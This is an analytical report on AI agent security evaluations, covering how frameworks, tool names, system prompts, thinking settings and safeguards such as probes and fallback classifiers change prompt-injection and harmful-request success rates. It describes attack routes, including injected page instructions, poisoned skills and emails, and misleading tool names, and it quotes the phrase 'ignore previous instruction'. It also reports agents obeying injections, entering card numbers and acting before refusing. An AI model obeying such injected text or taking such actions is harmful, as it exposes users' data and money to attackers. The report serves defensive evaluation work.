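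| Agent framework | Harmful user requests | Prompt injection | Deceptive pages | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 24.96% | 49.44% | 54.37% | 42.31% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 43.49% | 39.79% | 42.83% | 41.99% |
| Browser Use (vision) | 21.17% | 40.55% | 36.17% | 34.08% |
| Browser Use (text) | 25.87% | 35.38% | 37.13% | 33.84% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 32.75% | 8.04% | 24.02% | 21.80% |
| Agent-E | 8.48% | 25.16% | 23.01% | 20.24% |

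The best and worst frameworks are 22 percentage points apart. The best and worst models, averaged over the frameworks, are 19 points apart, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 22.90% and Qwen3-VL-30B at 41.73%. In this test, the choice of framework mattered about as much as the choice of model. Noise is too small to explain the spread, because the results had an average standard deviation of 1.73 points when Wu and colleagues repeated the benchmark three times with two of the models.

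The gap can be wider for a single model. GPT-4o resisted 83.79% of attacks in Agent-E and 42.89% in Skyvern 2.0. These percentages leave out attacks that failed only because the agent couldn't operate the page. Across all models, this exclusion left 61% of the tasks for Agent-E and 85% for Skyvern 2.0, so the two GPT-4o percentages cover somewhat different sets of attacks.

Agent-E has the lowest overall attack success rate (ASR) mainly because it rejects harmful requests from its own user. Skyvern 1.0's ASR against prompt injection was about a third of Agent-E's, and the two had nearly equal ASRs on deceptive pages. A company worried about outsiders rather than its own staff would reasonably ignore the results for harmful user requests and rank Skyvern 1.0 first.

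Some of the attacks contained no attack text. One was a course selection form with a credit card field. Among the prompt injection tasks, attacks of this kind succeeded 50.00% of the time in SeeAct, against 49.37% for pages with an injected instruction. Among the deceptive pages, they succeeded 41.27% of the time in the text version of Browser Use, against 36.30% for the rest. Wu and colleagues suggest that models can recognise phrases like "ignore previous instruction" as suspicious because of safety training, but have no such cue when a field looks ordinary. The benchmark therefore partly measures a tendency to fill in whatever fields a form contains, which a defence aimed at injected instructions would not fix.

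### Why model rankings can reverse

Wu and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic regression to separate the influence of the framework from that of the model. If p is the probability that an agent resists an attack, the regression has roughly this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = framework + model + (framework × model) + attack category + task

The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds of resisting, so odds of 3 mean three attacks resisted for every one that succeeds. The task term accounts for some attacks being harder to resist than others, whatever the agent. It is needed because all 42 combinations of framework and model faced the same tasks, so their results on any one task are not independent.

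The product term, called the interaction, is the important one for comparing models because it lets the effect of changing frameworks differ between models. Without it, changing frameworks would multiply every model's odds by the same factor, so all the scores would rise or fall but the models would stay in the same order.

| Share of attacks resisted | Agent-E | Skyvern 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.79% | 42.89% |
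| Qwen3-VL-235B | 82.16% | 50.72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.19% | 77.59% |

By these raw rates, switching from Skyvern 2.0 to Agent-E multiplies GPT-4o's odds of resisting by almost seven but lowers Claude Opus 4.5's odds by about an eighth. Claude Opus 4.5 is the most secure of the three models in Skyvern 2.0 and the least secure in Agent-E, so two teams that each used a different one of these frameworks would reach opposite conclusions about how it compares with the other models.

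The effects of the framework, the model and their interaction were all statistically significant, with p-values below 10^−45. These p-values rule out chance, but with so many results even a small effect can produce them, and an interaction can be significant without reversing any ranking. The evidence for the reversal is the percentages in the table. Wu and colleagues also checked whether excluding the tasks an agent couldn't perform had created the effects. All three remained significant even when they relabelled those cases in the most extreme ways possible.

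### Where a framework stops an attack

The six frameworks differ in several ways at once, so comparing their totals can't show which part made the difference. Wu and colleagues read the logs of resisted attacks to find the stage at which each one stopped. They calculated what share of the attacks that reached each stage ended there. They then changed individual parts of the frameworks and reran 100 tasks of the relevant kind, using GPT-4o throughout.

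How an agent interprets the user's goal affects how many harmful requests it stops. Agent-E's interpreter stopped 82.71% of them and Skyvern 2.0's stopped 8.13%, although both use a language model. When Wu and colleagues gave Agent-E the less detailed interpretation prompt from Skyvern 2.0, the share of harmful requests it stopped in the sampled tasks fell from 75.61% to 53.85%. A prompt that a developer may have written to make tasks run smoothly can therefore greatly affect security.

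Attacks on web pages enter at the next stage, when the framework reads the page. Agent-E extracts the text and elements relevant to the task, and 78.99% of these attacks stopped there. None of the frameworks that rely on screenshots stopped even 20% at that stage. An experiment by Wu and colleagues provides little evidence that Agent-E stops the attacks by filtering them out. When they showed the model every element of the page, the share stopped at this stage fell only from 56.94% to 50.70%. Those percentages are consistent with 41 of 72 attacks and 36 of 71, a difference small enough to be chance.

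The evidence on planning is stronger. Removing an instruction to stay with the user's goal from Skyvern 1.0's planning prompt reduced the share of attacks stopped at that stage from 70.73% to 54.05%. Agent-E is vulnerable at this stage because it divides the work among several roles. One model may summarise a malicious page as a plan with a step such as downloading a required file, and the next model treats that step as a legitimate instruction. Also giving Agent-E's planner the user's original request raised the share of attacks stopped at planning from 19.35% to 43.59%.

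The planning stage can also fail through repetition. In a job application like the one described earlier, Skyvern 1.0 initially recognised the credit card field as risky and left it blank. But an ordinary bug in detecting finished tasks meant that it didn't register its successful submission and kept starting again, which gave the attacker extra attempts. Over several rounds, the model described the field as unsafe, then irrelevant, and finally necessary, and entered the card number.

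Agent frameworks stop little harmful activity at the step where they carry out an action. Four of the six frameworks use fixed rules to turn a decision into browser commands, and these rules stopped no attacks. SeeAct and Skyvern 2.0 use a language model for this step, which stopped about a quarter of the remaining harmful user requests but under 5% of the attacks on web pages. A single click or form entry usually looks harmless out of context.

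The timing of execution matters too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, found that agents in Google's Agent Development Kit and OpenAI's Agents SDK often performed a harmful action and then refused the request. The likely cause is that these frameworks let the model issue several tool calls in a batch, before it has considered the consequences of each one. A scorer that reads only the agent's final message would record a refusal. Google's kit had the highest ASR in the study for attacks by third parties, 55.7%, while Claude Code, the most resistant agent, had about 25%. The agents also used different models, so the frameworks alone may not explain the gap.

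### The same attacker in two frameworks

In August 2026, the cybersecurity vendor Lasso Security published an experiment designed to change only the framework. The agent is the attacker. It talks to a simulated application, such as a bank's or hospital's assistant, and tries to extract the system prompt, obtain confidential data or elicit harmful content. The success rates therefore measure skill at attacking rather than resistance to attack, but they are still evidence of how far a framework can change what a model does.

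TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* describes a test in which Lasso ran five models in two frameworks, the open-source deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. Each combination attempted 20 missions five times, for a total of 1,000 attacks. The system prompt and the targets stayed the same, and Lasso told the agents to use only one tool, which sent a message to the target.

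Even so, the models received different text. Deepagents puts the user's system prompt first, followed by about 7,000 characters of its own instructions. The Claude Agent SDK adds one short line before the system prompt and puts most of its instructions in its tool descriptions, which total more than 28,000 characters. A developer who looks only at the system prompt they wrote can't see either layout.

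*AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports many cases in which a model completed attacks in one framework and failed at them entirely in the other. These differences were hidden in the averages over all the attacks, where the two frameworks looked almost identical.

Such cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because five runs per mission is a small sample. If a model has a 20% chance of success on every run in both frameworks, it fails all five runs in a given framework 33% of the time. The chance that exactly one framework shows a success is then 2 × 0.33 × 0.67, or 44%, so two identical frameworks could produce many such cases by chance. Real missions vary in difficulty, which lowers the number expected by chance. Rerunning the missions in a single framework would show how large this reduction is.

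The results for individual models are better evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well in both frameworks, according to Underhill. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar totals in both, but was much better at extracting system prompts in one and at eliciting harmful content in the other. Lasso attributes this to models giving more weight to an objective near the end of a long prompt than to one followed by thousands of characters of other text. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the objective's position separately from everything else.

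Kimi K2.6 showed the largest difference, with a success rate of about 1% in the Claude Agent SDK and 24% in deepagents. A protocol fault explains the difference. The SDK sends messages in Anthropic's format, so Lasso had to use a translation layer to connect it to other companies' models. TechTalks reports that Kimi's attacks lasted an average of 14.3 turns in deepagents and 1.0 in the SDK, where the translation disrupted the calls to its tool. Because Kimi's attacks barely started in the SDK, the low success rate there doesn't show that the SDK makes Kimi harmless.

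Kimi also distorts the averages. By TechTalks' count, it won 22 times in deepagents and once in the SDK, a difference worth about four percentage points in a framework's average over 500 attacks. Since the two averages were still almost identical, the other four models together probably did better in the SDK. If so, the averages nearly tied partly because a technical fault happened to offset the other models' better results in the SDK.

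A content filter on the shared cloud service blocked around 20 of the attacks GPT-5.4 ran through deepagents, on four missions, but none of those it ran through the SDK on the same missions. The two frameworks package their requests differently, and this evidently affected whether the filter blocked them.

### One Claude model in several frameworks

*SADF — Synthetic Agent Deception Framework* (2026) compares how often attacks on the same model succeed in different agent frameworks. Julie Brunias presented the work at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2026 (Callahan, 2026). The project ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four popular frameworks with simulated tools, using the same 32 attacks 20 times in each. Attacks succeeded in 11.9% of runs in CrewAI, 18.1% in LangChain, 20.0% in AutoGen and 31.1% in SmolAgents.

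The highest rate is 2.6 times the lowest. Callahan quotes the project's suggestion that SmolAgents writes out its reasoning step by step and so feeds the results of earlier tool calls back to the model, giving a malicious instruction in them another chance to take effect. CrewAI keeps tasks more separate. Neither explanation comes from an experiment that changed only the feature in question.

The project also tested the model without any framework, and 15.6% of the attacks succeeded. This figure rests on 32 runs, and its 95% confidence interval, about 7% to 32%, includes the rates for all four frameworks. It is therefore too imprecise to show whether CrewAI makes Claude safer or the other three make it less safe. The project's repository also contains fabricated results from an earlier version. The project has labelled them as fabricated, replaced them and published terminal logs for the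 new runs, but an independent rerun would still be worth having before anyone relies on the order of the frameworks.

*ClawSafety* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two other frameworks and found that the most effective route of attack changed. In OpenClaw, attacks hidden in a skill, a file of instructions that extends what the agent can do, succeeded 55.0% of the time, compared with 45.0% for email and 20.0% for web pages. In Nanobot, email attacks succeeded most often, at 62.5%, compared with 50.0% for skills. Nanobot would therefore look slightly safer than OpenClaw in a test that used only poisoned skills, but considerably less safe in one that used only email.

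### Which tools the agent has and what they are called

A tester also chooses the tools. An agent that can't send messages can't email a security code to an attacker, even if the model would follow the instruction to do so. Removing the tool would bring the ASR for that scenario to zero. This would be a real improvement for any product that doesn't need to send mail, but the lower ASR wouldn't measure how well the model resists the attack.

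Tool names and descriptions affect which tool an agent picks, because the model has little other information to base the choice on. *ToolTweak* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites a tool's name and description to make agents choose it over its competitors. Random choice would have selected the target tool 20% of the time. An agent based on DeepSeek chose it around 60% of the time, and agents based on Gemini and Llama typically chose it between 20% and 40% of the time. Earlier attacks of this kind had changed only descriptions, but the paper found that names also had a strong influence.

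This matters for suites like Agent Security Bench, where an attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool, because whoever builds the test must choose that tool's name. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), a study of tools that web pages offer to visiting agents, measured the effect of different names and descriptions on three models in four scenarios. In its main attack, which put malicious text in the tool's description, the agents called the tool 59% of the time on average. A version with a long description averaged 36%. A version with a plausible, businesslike name and no malicious text in its description averaged 39%, and agents never called a variant whose name did not match any existing tool's.

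The paper concludes that this type of attack needs both the right name and the right description, but the 39% result shows that a good name can sometimes be enough. The effect also varied by model. One model called the tool 62% of the time in the main attack and 12% of the time with the plausible name alone, while another called it 38% and 50% of the time. Either model could appear more secure, depending on how the tester wrote the tool. The order in which the framework lists its tools can also matter, although few teams choose it deliberately.

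Even with the tools fixed, the tester must choose which one returns the malicious text. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) used one framework and 20 scenarios, each with a set sequence of tool calls, and moved the injection from one call to another, calculating a separate ASR for each position. A team that always put the text in the same position would report only one of those figures. With 20 scenarios, each success changes the ASR by five percentage points, so small differences between positions would mean little.

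Results also vary with the services behind the tools. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of more than 50 services, agents were more vulnerable in communication tools such as Gmail, WhatsApp and Calendar than in PayPal, online shops and travel booking. Agents handling money often ignored obvious injections in tool descriptions. The attackers' goals also differed between services, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent would be warier of the same instruction in PayPal than in Gmail.

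### Terminals, desktops and browsers

In Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attack success appears to depend heavily on the environment. In coding tasks, Gray Swan's attack tool Shade never succeeded, even with 200 attempts per scenario. On a graphical desktop, where the agent looks at the screen and operates a mouse and keyboard, Shade succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and in 78.6% of scenarios with 200. Both tests used extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting, and no added safeguards.

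The system card doesn't support VentureBeat's description of this as the same attack moved from one environment to another. Anthropic says it asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker for the desktop test because the earlier version had become too easy, since Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had reached an ASR of 0%. The coding results for Opus 4.5 are unchanged from that model's own system card, which suggests that the coding test still used the earlier attacker.

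| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | Extended thinking: 1 attempt | Extended thinking: 200 attempts | Standard thinking: 1 attempt | Standard thinking: 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Desktop, earlier attacker | 0% | 0% | 0.29% | 7.14% |
| Desktop, stronger attacker | 17.8% | 78.6% | 20.0% | 85.7% |

With the earlier attacker and extended thinking, coding and the desktop don't differ. With standard thinking they differ slightly, and 7.14% is consistent with one scenario out of 14. Nearly all of the well-known gap appears only when the attacker changes. The desktop may still be the more dangerous environment, since an equally strong attacker might have failed in coding, but the card doesn't include that test. Anthropic also notes that the desktop scenarios were simplified and that the agent could always find the injection, so real attacks would probably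 succeed less often.

Which of the two environments is safer also varies by model. In Anthropic's later tests of Claude Opus 5, described in the previous section, attacks broke 27 of 40 coding scenarios but only one desktop scenario. The Opus 4.6 results had suggested the opposite, that coding agents were safe and desktop agents were not.

Browser results for Opus 4.6 varied just as much, even though the environment did not change. Its system card reports that attackers with 10 attempts succeeded in 2.83% of 389 browser scenarios, with standard thinking and no safeguards. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of a later Anthropic system card, gives 80.41% for the same model in a newer browser test without safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview had an ASR of 0.68% in that test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a more recent result of 0% for Opus 5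 across 129 browser scenarios. Evidently, scores from different tests are not comparable just because the tests share the label "browser use".

Wu and colleagues compared text and images more cleanly by running Browser Use once with a text version of each page and once with visual input. The overall ASR was 33.84% with text and 34.08% with visual input. With visual input, prompt injection worked about five percentage points more often and deceptive design about one point less often. At least in this framework, switching from text to visual input had a far smaller effect than the Opus 4.6 figures seem to imply.

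### Artefacts and real differences

When two configurations give different scores, it is more useful to ask whether the cause of the difference would also be present in the product people use than to treat one score as correct and the other as an error.

Agent-E's goal interpreter would count as part of the product, because a customer who installs Agent-E also gets the interpreter. Its protection is real even though it doesn't come from the model. A framework that executes a batch of actions before the model has considered them is also part of the product, and its effect on security is just as real. A stronger attacker in the desktop test belongs to the test, which makes the desktop and coding scores for Opus 4.6 unsuitable for comparing the two products.

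Kimi's 1% result in the Claude Agent SDK correctly describes that combination, since a criminal who connected Kimi to the SDK through the same translation layer would also get almost nowhere. But it is not a good estimate of Kimi's ability, because it is an artefact of the setup and could disappear with the next software update. In a defensive test, the same fault would make a model look secure because it had stopped working. Testing each agent on harmless versions of the tasks, as Wu and colleagues did, exposes most failures of this kind.

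Tests of general ability have the same problem. *How good is your harness?* analysed scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and found that choosing the best framework brought gains comparable to choosing the best model. Some frameworks also worked better with some models than with others, as Wu and colleagues found in security. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two configurations of the same coding framework, one of which shortened old tool results as the conversation grew and responded to stalled work. The number of tasks the agent completed differed between the configurations, and the paper recommends evaluating the model and its framework as a single unit.

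For security, the case for that recommendation is strong when someone is deciding whether to deploy a particular product. It is less helpful to a developer who wants to choose a model before building a framework around it. For that developer, an average over several frameworks would be a better guide than a score from one, provided the individual results are also published. In Wu and colleagues' data, Claude Opus 4.5 has the best average of the seven models, but a developer building something like Agent-E would have been safer with GPT-4o.

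## System prompts, reasoning modes and active safeguards

After choosing a model and a framework, a team still has to decide what to put in the system prompt, how much the model reasons before it acts, and which protections to run around it. Each of these settings can more than double the model's ASR without changing the model itself.

### What the system prompt contains

An agent's system prompt typically describes its role, the rules for its tools and what it must not do. A tester can leave it empty, copy the one from the vendor's product, or write one that warns about attacks. An empty prompt suits a comparison between models because it avoids using text written for one vendor's product, which could favour that vendor's model. The vendor's prompt reproduces what customers get. A prompt with a warning lets the tester measure how much instructions alone can protect the agent.

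The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 uses more than one of these options. Anthropic tested malicious coding requests with the prompt from Claude Code, its coding agent. It ran some of its safety tests with no system prompt on Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, and again on the claude.ai website with a nearly final production prompt. The production prompt's safety instructions made the model handle harmful requests better. For the previous model, Fable 5, Anthropic reports that updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with some child safety problems that it still planned to address in training. Companies that use the model through Anthropic's API with their own system prompt do not get those updates.

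### ASB's three prompt defences

Those results concern harmful requests from users. For prompt injection, the best evidence comes from Agent Security Bench (ASB), which includes three text-only defences. "Instructional prevention" is the warning around the user's task that made Llama-3.1-8B both safer and less useful. The "sandwich defence" repeats the task after every tool result, so the model never reads an injected instruction last. "Delimiters" are markers placed around the task and defined in the system prompt.

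Bounite and Iklassov tested each defence on six open-weight agents, with 400 attack cases per run. They measured every combination twice, with different random seeds. The table gives the change in ASR in percentage points for each measurement, so a negative number means fewer successful attacks.

| Agent | Warning around the task | Task repeated | Markers around the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −26.2 / −25.1 | −0.3 / −0.3 | +5.3 / +5.6 |
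| Llama-3.1-8B | −23.0 / −21.2 | −4.5 / −1.8 | −14.8 / −11.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −10.0 / −8.5 | +0.8 / −0.5 | −8.2 / −8.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | −4.2 / −3.2 | −3.0 / −2.2 | +18.0 / +20.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.0 / +2.5 | −18.5 / −16.0 | −15.2 / −14.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +2.2 / +3.2 | +0.2 / +0.2 | +1.5 / +2.6 |

Only five of the eighteen effects pass the paper's strictest test, which checks whether incidental details of a run could have reversed them. They are the warning's effects on Mistral-Nemo-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and the markers' effects on Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-8B. The two marker effects are in opposite directions, although both models are from the same family and about the same size.

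That is enough to reverse a ranking. With no defence, the ASR was 9.8% for Qwen3-8B and 19.8% for Qwen3.5-9B, so Qwen3-8B looked twice as secure. With a defence that put markers around the task, the rates were 27.8% and 11.6%, and Qwen3.5-9B looked more than twice as secure. A tester could reasonably call either comparison fair, because both agents received the same prompt in each.

Some of the reductions in ASR came from agents that stopped using their tools, which also made them complete fewer legitimate tasks. The markers cut Qwen3.5-9B's success on legitimate tasks from 33.5% to 14.8%, and the warning cut it to 18.0%. Repeating the task did much less harm to utility, and five of the six agents completed slightly more legitimate tasks with it than without it. On Qwen3-32B, it also came with the largest drop in ASR of the three defences, though that drop did not pass the strict test.

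A prompt's effect on one model is therefore poor evidence of its effect on another. A developer who adopted the warning because of the Mistral-Nemo-12B result, then switched to Gemma-3-27B, would have no reason to expect protection from it. In *EvoSafeHarness*, Xiao (2026) has a program search for a written policy and a set of code checks for each combination of model and domain, because rules strict enough for one model may block too much of another's legitimate work. On the DecodingTrust-Agent tests, the tailored protections reduced the average ASR from 45.6% to 10.0% and lowered utility by 3.3 points. On AgentDojo, the ASR was 0.0%. That result does not imply immunity, because Xiao claims only a mean ASR below 20% under an adaptive attack with a budget of 16 refinements.

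### Reminders at the moment of action

Prompts can also help agents avoid risks they can already recognise. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) found that agents could often recognise a risk when asked about it and still take the risky action. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised the test pass rate from 18.3% to 55.2% for an agent based on Claude 3.5, and from 18.6% to 49.1% for one based on GPT-4. The tests involved risky actions without an attacker, and both models are now old.

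*REDAgentBench* (Chen et al., 2026) looked for the same gap under attack, using 1,661 cases, six models and three agent frameworks. In 17.92% of the harmful actions it confirmed, the agent had stated the relevant rule before breaking it. The researchers then replayed harmful cases with one of three texts added: a reminder of the specific policy that applied to the case, a self-reminder, or neutral text as a control.

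The policy reminder cut the confirmed violation rate by 74.19 percentage points and prevented 368 of 434 harmful actions. These figures are consistent if the replay covered 496 cases, which would mean the rate fell from about 87% to about 13%. The self-reminder helped moderately, and the neutral text made no meaningful difference. The replay contained only cases that had already gone wrong, and some of them would have gone right on a second run by chance. The neutral text serves as a control that lets readers separate this chance improvement from the reminder's effect.

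The 74-point figure is still a poor forecast of how well an ordinary security warning would work. Whoever wrote the reminders knew which rule each case would test, whereas someone writing a system prompt has to guess. In the replayed cases, the agent had also recognised the rule and broken it anyway, so a reminder was unusually likely to help. An agent that never notices the conflict might respond differently.

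### Runs labelled "without thinking"

Testers often run a model both with and without thinking. In several of Anthropic's recent system cards, runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had used adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model decides how much to reason. Anthropic disclosed the error in September 2026, after Gray Swan found it in its own evaluations.

When a program calls a model without setting a parameter, the vendor's default applies. Gray Swan's code did not set the thinking parameter, and Anthropic had changed the default for its latest models to turn thinking on. The same code therefore tested older models without thinking and newer ones with it. The code ran without crashing, and the results were still labeled with the setting the testers had intended.

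Under those labels, a comparison of the two modes would have been between two kinds of thinking and probably found little difference. Comparing model generations would also have been misleading, because any benefit of reasoning would have looked like the result of better training. The corrected results, all without added safeguards, show how much the labels could have distorted these comparisons. Each figure is the share of attempts that succeeded.

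| Gray Swan's test | Opus 5, thinking | Opus 5, no thinking | Sonnet 5, thinking | Sonnet 5, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 2.68% | 3.61% | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 84.94% | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Desktop | 0.18% | 3.57% | 2.25% | 4.86% |

Thinking usually lowered the attack success rate. Against the stronger coding attacker, it halved the rate for Sonnet 5 but slightly raised it for Opus 5. The largest relative difference was on the desktop, where 5 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking and 100 without. Opus 5 looks about twelve times as secure as Sonnet 5 there when both use thinking, but the two are fairly close without it.

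Setting every parameter explicitly prevents this error, and checking a few logged responses for reasoning would catch it. Neither step makes all models comparable, because customers can't turn thinking off for Fable 5.1. A tester who wants to include that model can compare every model with thinking on or compare each at its default, though the amount of reasoning may then differ between models.

### Scores with and without safeguards

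In Shade's first test on 40 coding scenarios, Anthropic's injection probes reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%, a 78% drop. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt fell by only 42%, from 31 to 18, because an attacker with 200 attempts needs just one to succeed.

The stronger version of Shade gives a less uniform picture. These are again shares of attempts, with thinking on.

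| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Earlier attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The probes removed about four fifths of the stronger attacker's successes on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 but only a fifth of those on Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 is clearly the most secure of the three without probes, and Fable 5.1 is the most secure with them. The probes may help Sonnet 5 less because attacks subtle enough to fool it also tend to fool the probes, though Anthropic does not test this. Because a safeguard's effect can vary this much between models, the percentage reduction measured on one cannot be applied to another.

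The comparison is also noisy when attack success rates are low. With thinking off, the earlier attacker broke four scenarios on Sonnet 5 without probes and seven with them. The success rates per attempt were 0.15% and 0.20%, or roughly 12 and 16 successes out of 8,000 attempts, so the difference is not evidence that the probes made attacks easier.

For browser agents, Anthropic tested a stronger set of safeguards called auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. An attack must then get past a check on incoming data and another on the agent's action. Across 110 scenarios with 10 attempts each, the attack success rate for Fable 5.1 fell from 2.64% to zero. The attacks came from earlier testing against Claude Opus 4.7, so the result does not show how well auto mode resists attacks developed against it.

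The test ran in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work. Cowork always runs the probes, and Anthropic turned them off only for the comparison. A Cowork user who leaves auto mode off has the probes but not the extra classifier, and the published comparison has no figure for that configuration. For that user, the 2.64% measured without safeguards is probably too high, and the 0% measured with both may be too low.

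### When another model answers

Fable 5.1's classifiers pass some requests to Claude Opus 4.8 to prevent misuse, not to block prompt injection. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the earlier Fable 5, explains that the system can also refuse a flagged prompt outright and that it tells the user when the older model takes over.

The resulting score is a weighted average. If a share f of requests goes to the older model, then:

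product ASR = f × (ASR of requests the older model answers) + (1 − f) × (ASR of requests the newer model answers)

In the first coding test, the older model's share, f, was 95%. Its rate was 9.77% and the newer model's was zero, which gives a weighted average of 9.28%, close to the published 9.26%. The share was 99% for Fable 5, 57% for Opus 5 and zero for Sonnet 5, so a table of four model names compares four different mixtures.

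With the stronger attacker, about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests went to Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The 40 scenarios were the same as before, so the lower share probably reflects different wording in the attacks. If so, an attacker can influence which model it faces, and might include cybersecurity language to get the weaker model.

Fable 5.1 alone might have an ASR above zero, because the classifier did not pick the requests at random. The requests it left with Fable 5.1 contained less that looked like hacking, and attacks on them may have been easier to resist. The browser test has the same problem. By Anthropic's percentages, around 120 of the 1,100 attempts fell back to Opus 4.8, and 20 of them succeeded, about one in six. Of the roughly 920 that stayed with Fable 5.1, eight succeeded, or fewer than one in a hundred. Part of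 that gap may come from the kinds of scenarios that trigger the fallback. Only a run with the classifiers switched off would show how Fable 5.1 handles the same attacks.

A fallback does not always weaken security. On Gray Swan's benchmark of replayed attacks, the success rate was about the same whether rollouts fell back (0.06%) or stayed with Fable 5.1 (0.07%).

### The bare model or the deployed product

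Anthropic now argues for testing the product, because the public version is what most users will experience. Its coding results are good evidence for this. A test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed a weakness that customers face, which arises when a misuse classifier interacts with attacks of a different kind. In the earlier Fable 5 card, Anthropic instead reported agent security results for Mythos 5 "and by extension Fable 5". That extension looked doubtful for coding once testers counted the fallback, since Opus 4.8 answered nearly everything there.

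The case for testing the bare model is that safeguards vary by product and can change quickly. A developer who builds an agent on the API may not have the probes, and a vendor can retune a classifier without renaming the model. Anthropic adjusted Fable 5.1's classifiers to flag fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. On the replayed-attack benchmark, the fallback share was 60% for Fable 5 and 23% for Fable 5.1. A product's score can therefore change between releases even if the underlying models are equally resistant. Testing the bare model also shows how much resistance remains when an attack gets past the filters.

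Comparisons between companies are hard under either approach. On the same benchmark, Gray Swan ran the Claude models without injection probes but with the misuse classifiers and fallback on. Anthropic understands that other developers' models ran on their public endpoints, which may include extra protections. The published ranking may therefore compare partly protected systems with fully protected ones, and readers can't tell which are which.

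A customer deciding whether to let Cowork read their mail needs the product's score, measured with the same safeguards they will have. Developers choosing a model for a new agent need the score for the model without safeguards, and should then test again with their own prompt and filters. The difference between the two scores measures what the safeguards add, provided both runs use the same attacks and the same model answers in both. If there is a fallback model, evaluators should report the share of requests it handled alongside the score, with a separate rate for each model that answered.

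Outside testers can't always measure a model both with and without its safeguards. Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on, as a security precaution for its more capable models. A score without the classifiers for a model like Fable 5.1 would therefore have to come from Anthropic.

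## Noise and unrecorded settings

Two runs of the same test can produce different attack success rates (ASRs) even when a team holds the attacks, framework, prompts and safeguards constant. Some of the difference is noise, which repeat runs reveal. The rest comes from unrecorded settings, such as the order in which tools are listed for the model, and repeat runs can fail to reveal their effects at all.

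### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 0 the server always picks the most probable token, but the same input often still gives different outputs because the probabilities vary slightly from run to run.

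Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *Inquest* (2026), a paper on agents that locate software faults, explains that servers process many requests in batches, and that the make-up of a batch changes the order of such sums. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change.

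*ReFold* (2026), which tests ways to compress a coding agent's context, ran seven configurations twice each on the same 50 tasks at temperature 0. In six of them, the total number of solved tasks changed by only one to three between runs, but two to seven tasks went from solved to unsolved and two to seven went the other way. In the seventh, the agent solved 17 tasks in the first run and 25 in the second.

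Bounite and Iklassov ran open models on their own server at temperature 0, sending one request at a time to avoid batching. Repeats on the same running copy of the server gave the same verdict on every case, but two copies with identical settings disagreed on up to 116 of 397 InjecAgent cases. One copy had compiled its code and the other had loaded a compiled version from a cache. Bounite and Iklassov suspect that the two used different low-level routines and so rounded differently, though they did not isolate the cause.

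The test environment also adds noise. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) describes two runs of a desktop task that shared their first four steps, diverged at the fifth and received opposite scores. Even after a clean restart, the first screenshot, which the model uses to choose its next click, differs in details such as the clock and notifications. Adaptive attackers are also partly random. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark that tests web agents with such an attacker, therefore repeated its whole evaluation three times on one model, with fresh randomness for the attacker each time.

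### How often a rerun changes the verdict

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this noise on AgentDojo in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*. They replayed each rollout up to the point where the agent first reads the injection, then ran the rest several times (for most models, eight times without thinking and four times with it). Every run of a case started from a byte-identical prompt, so the runs could differ only in what happened afterwards.

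If an agent obeys an injection with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is zero when the agent always or never obeys, and 50% when p is one half. To summarise a whole test, Jia and colleagues calculate the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between cases rather than between runs of the same case:

V = Var(p) / [ASR × (1 − ASR)]

V is 1 if every case always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if all cases have the same odds. It follows that two runs of a test disagree, on average, on this share of the cases:

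2 × ASR × (1 − ASR) × (1 − V)

| Model and AgentDojo suite | ASR | V | Cases on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, travel, no thinking | 49% | 0.90 | 5% |
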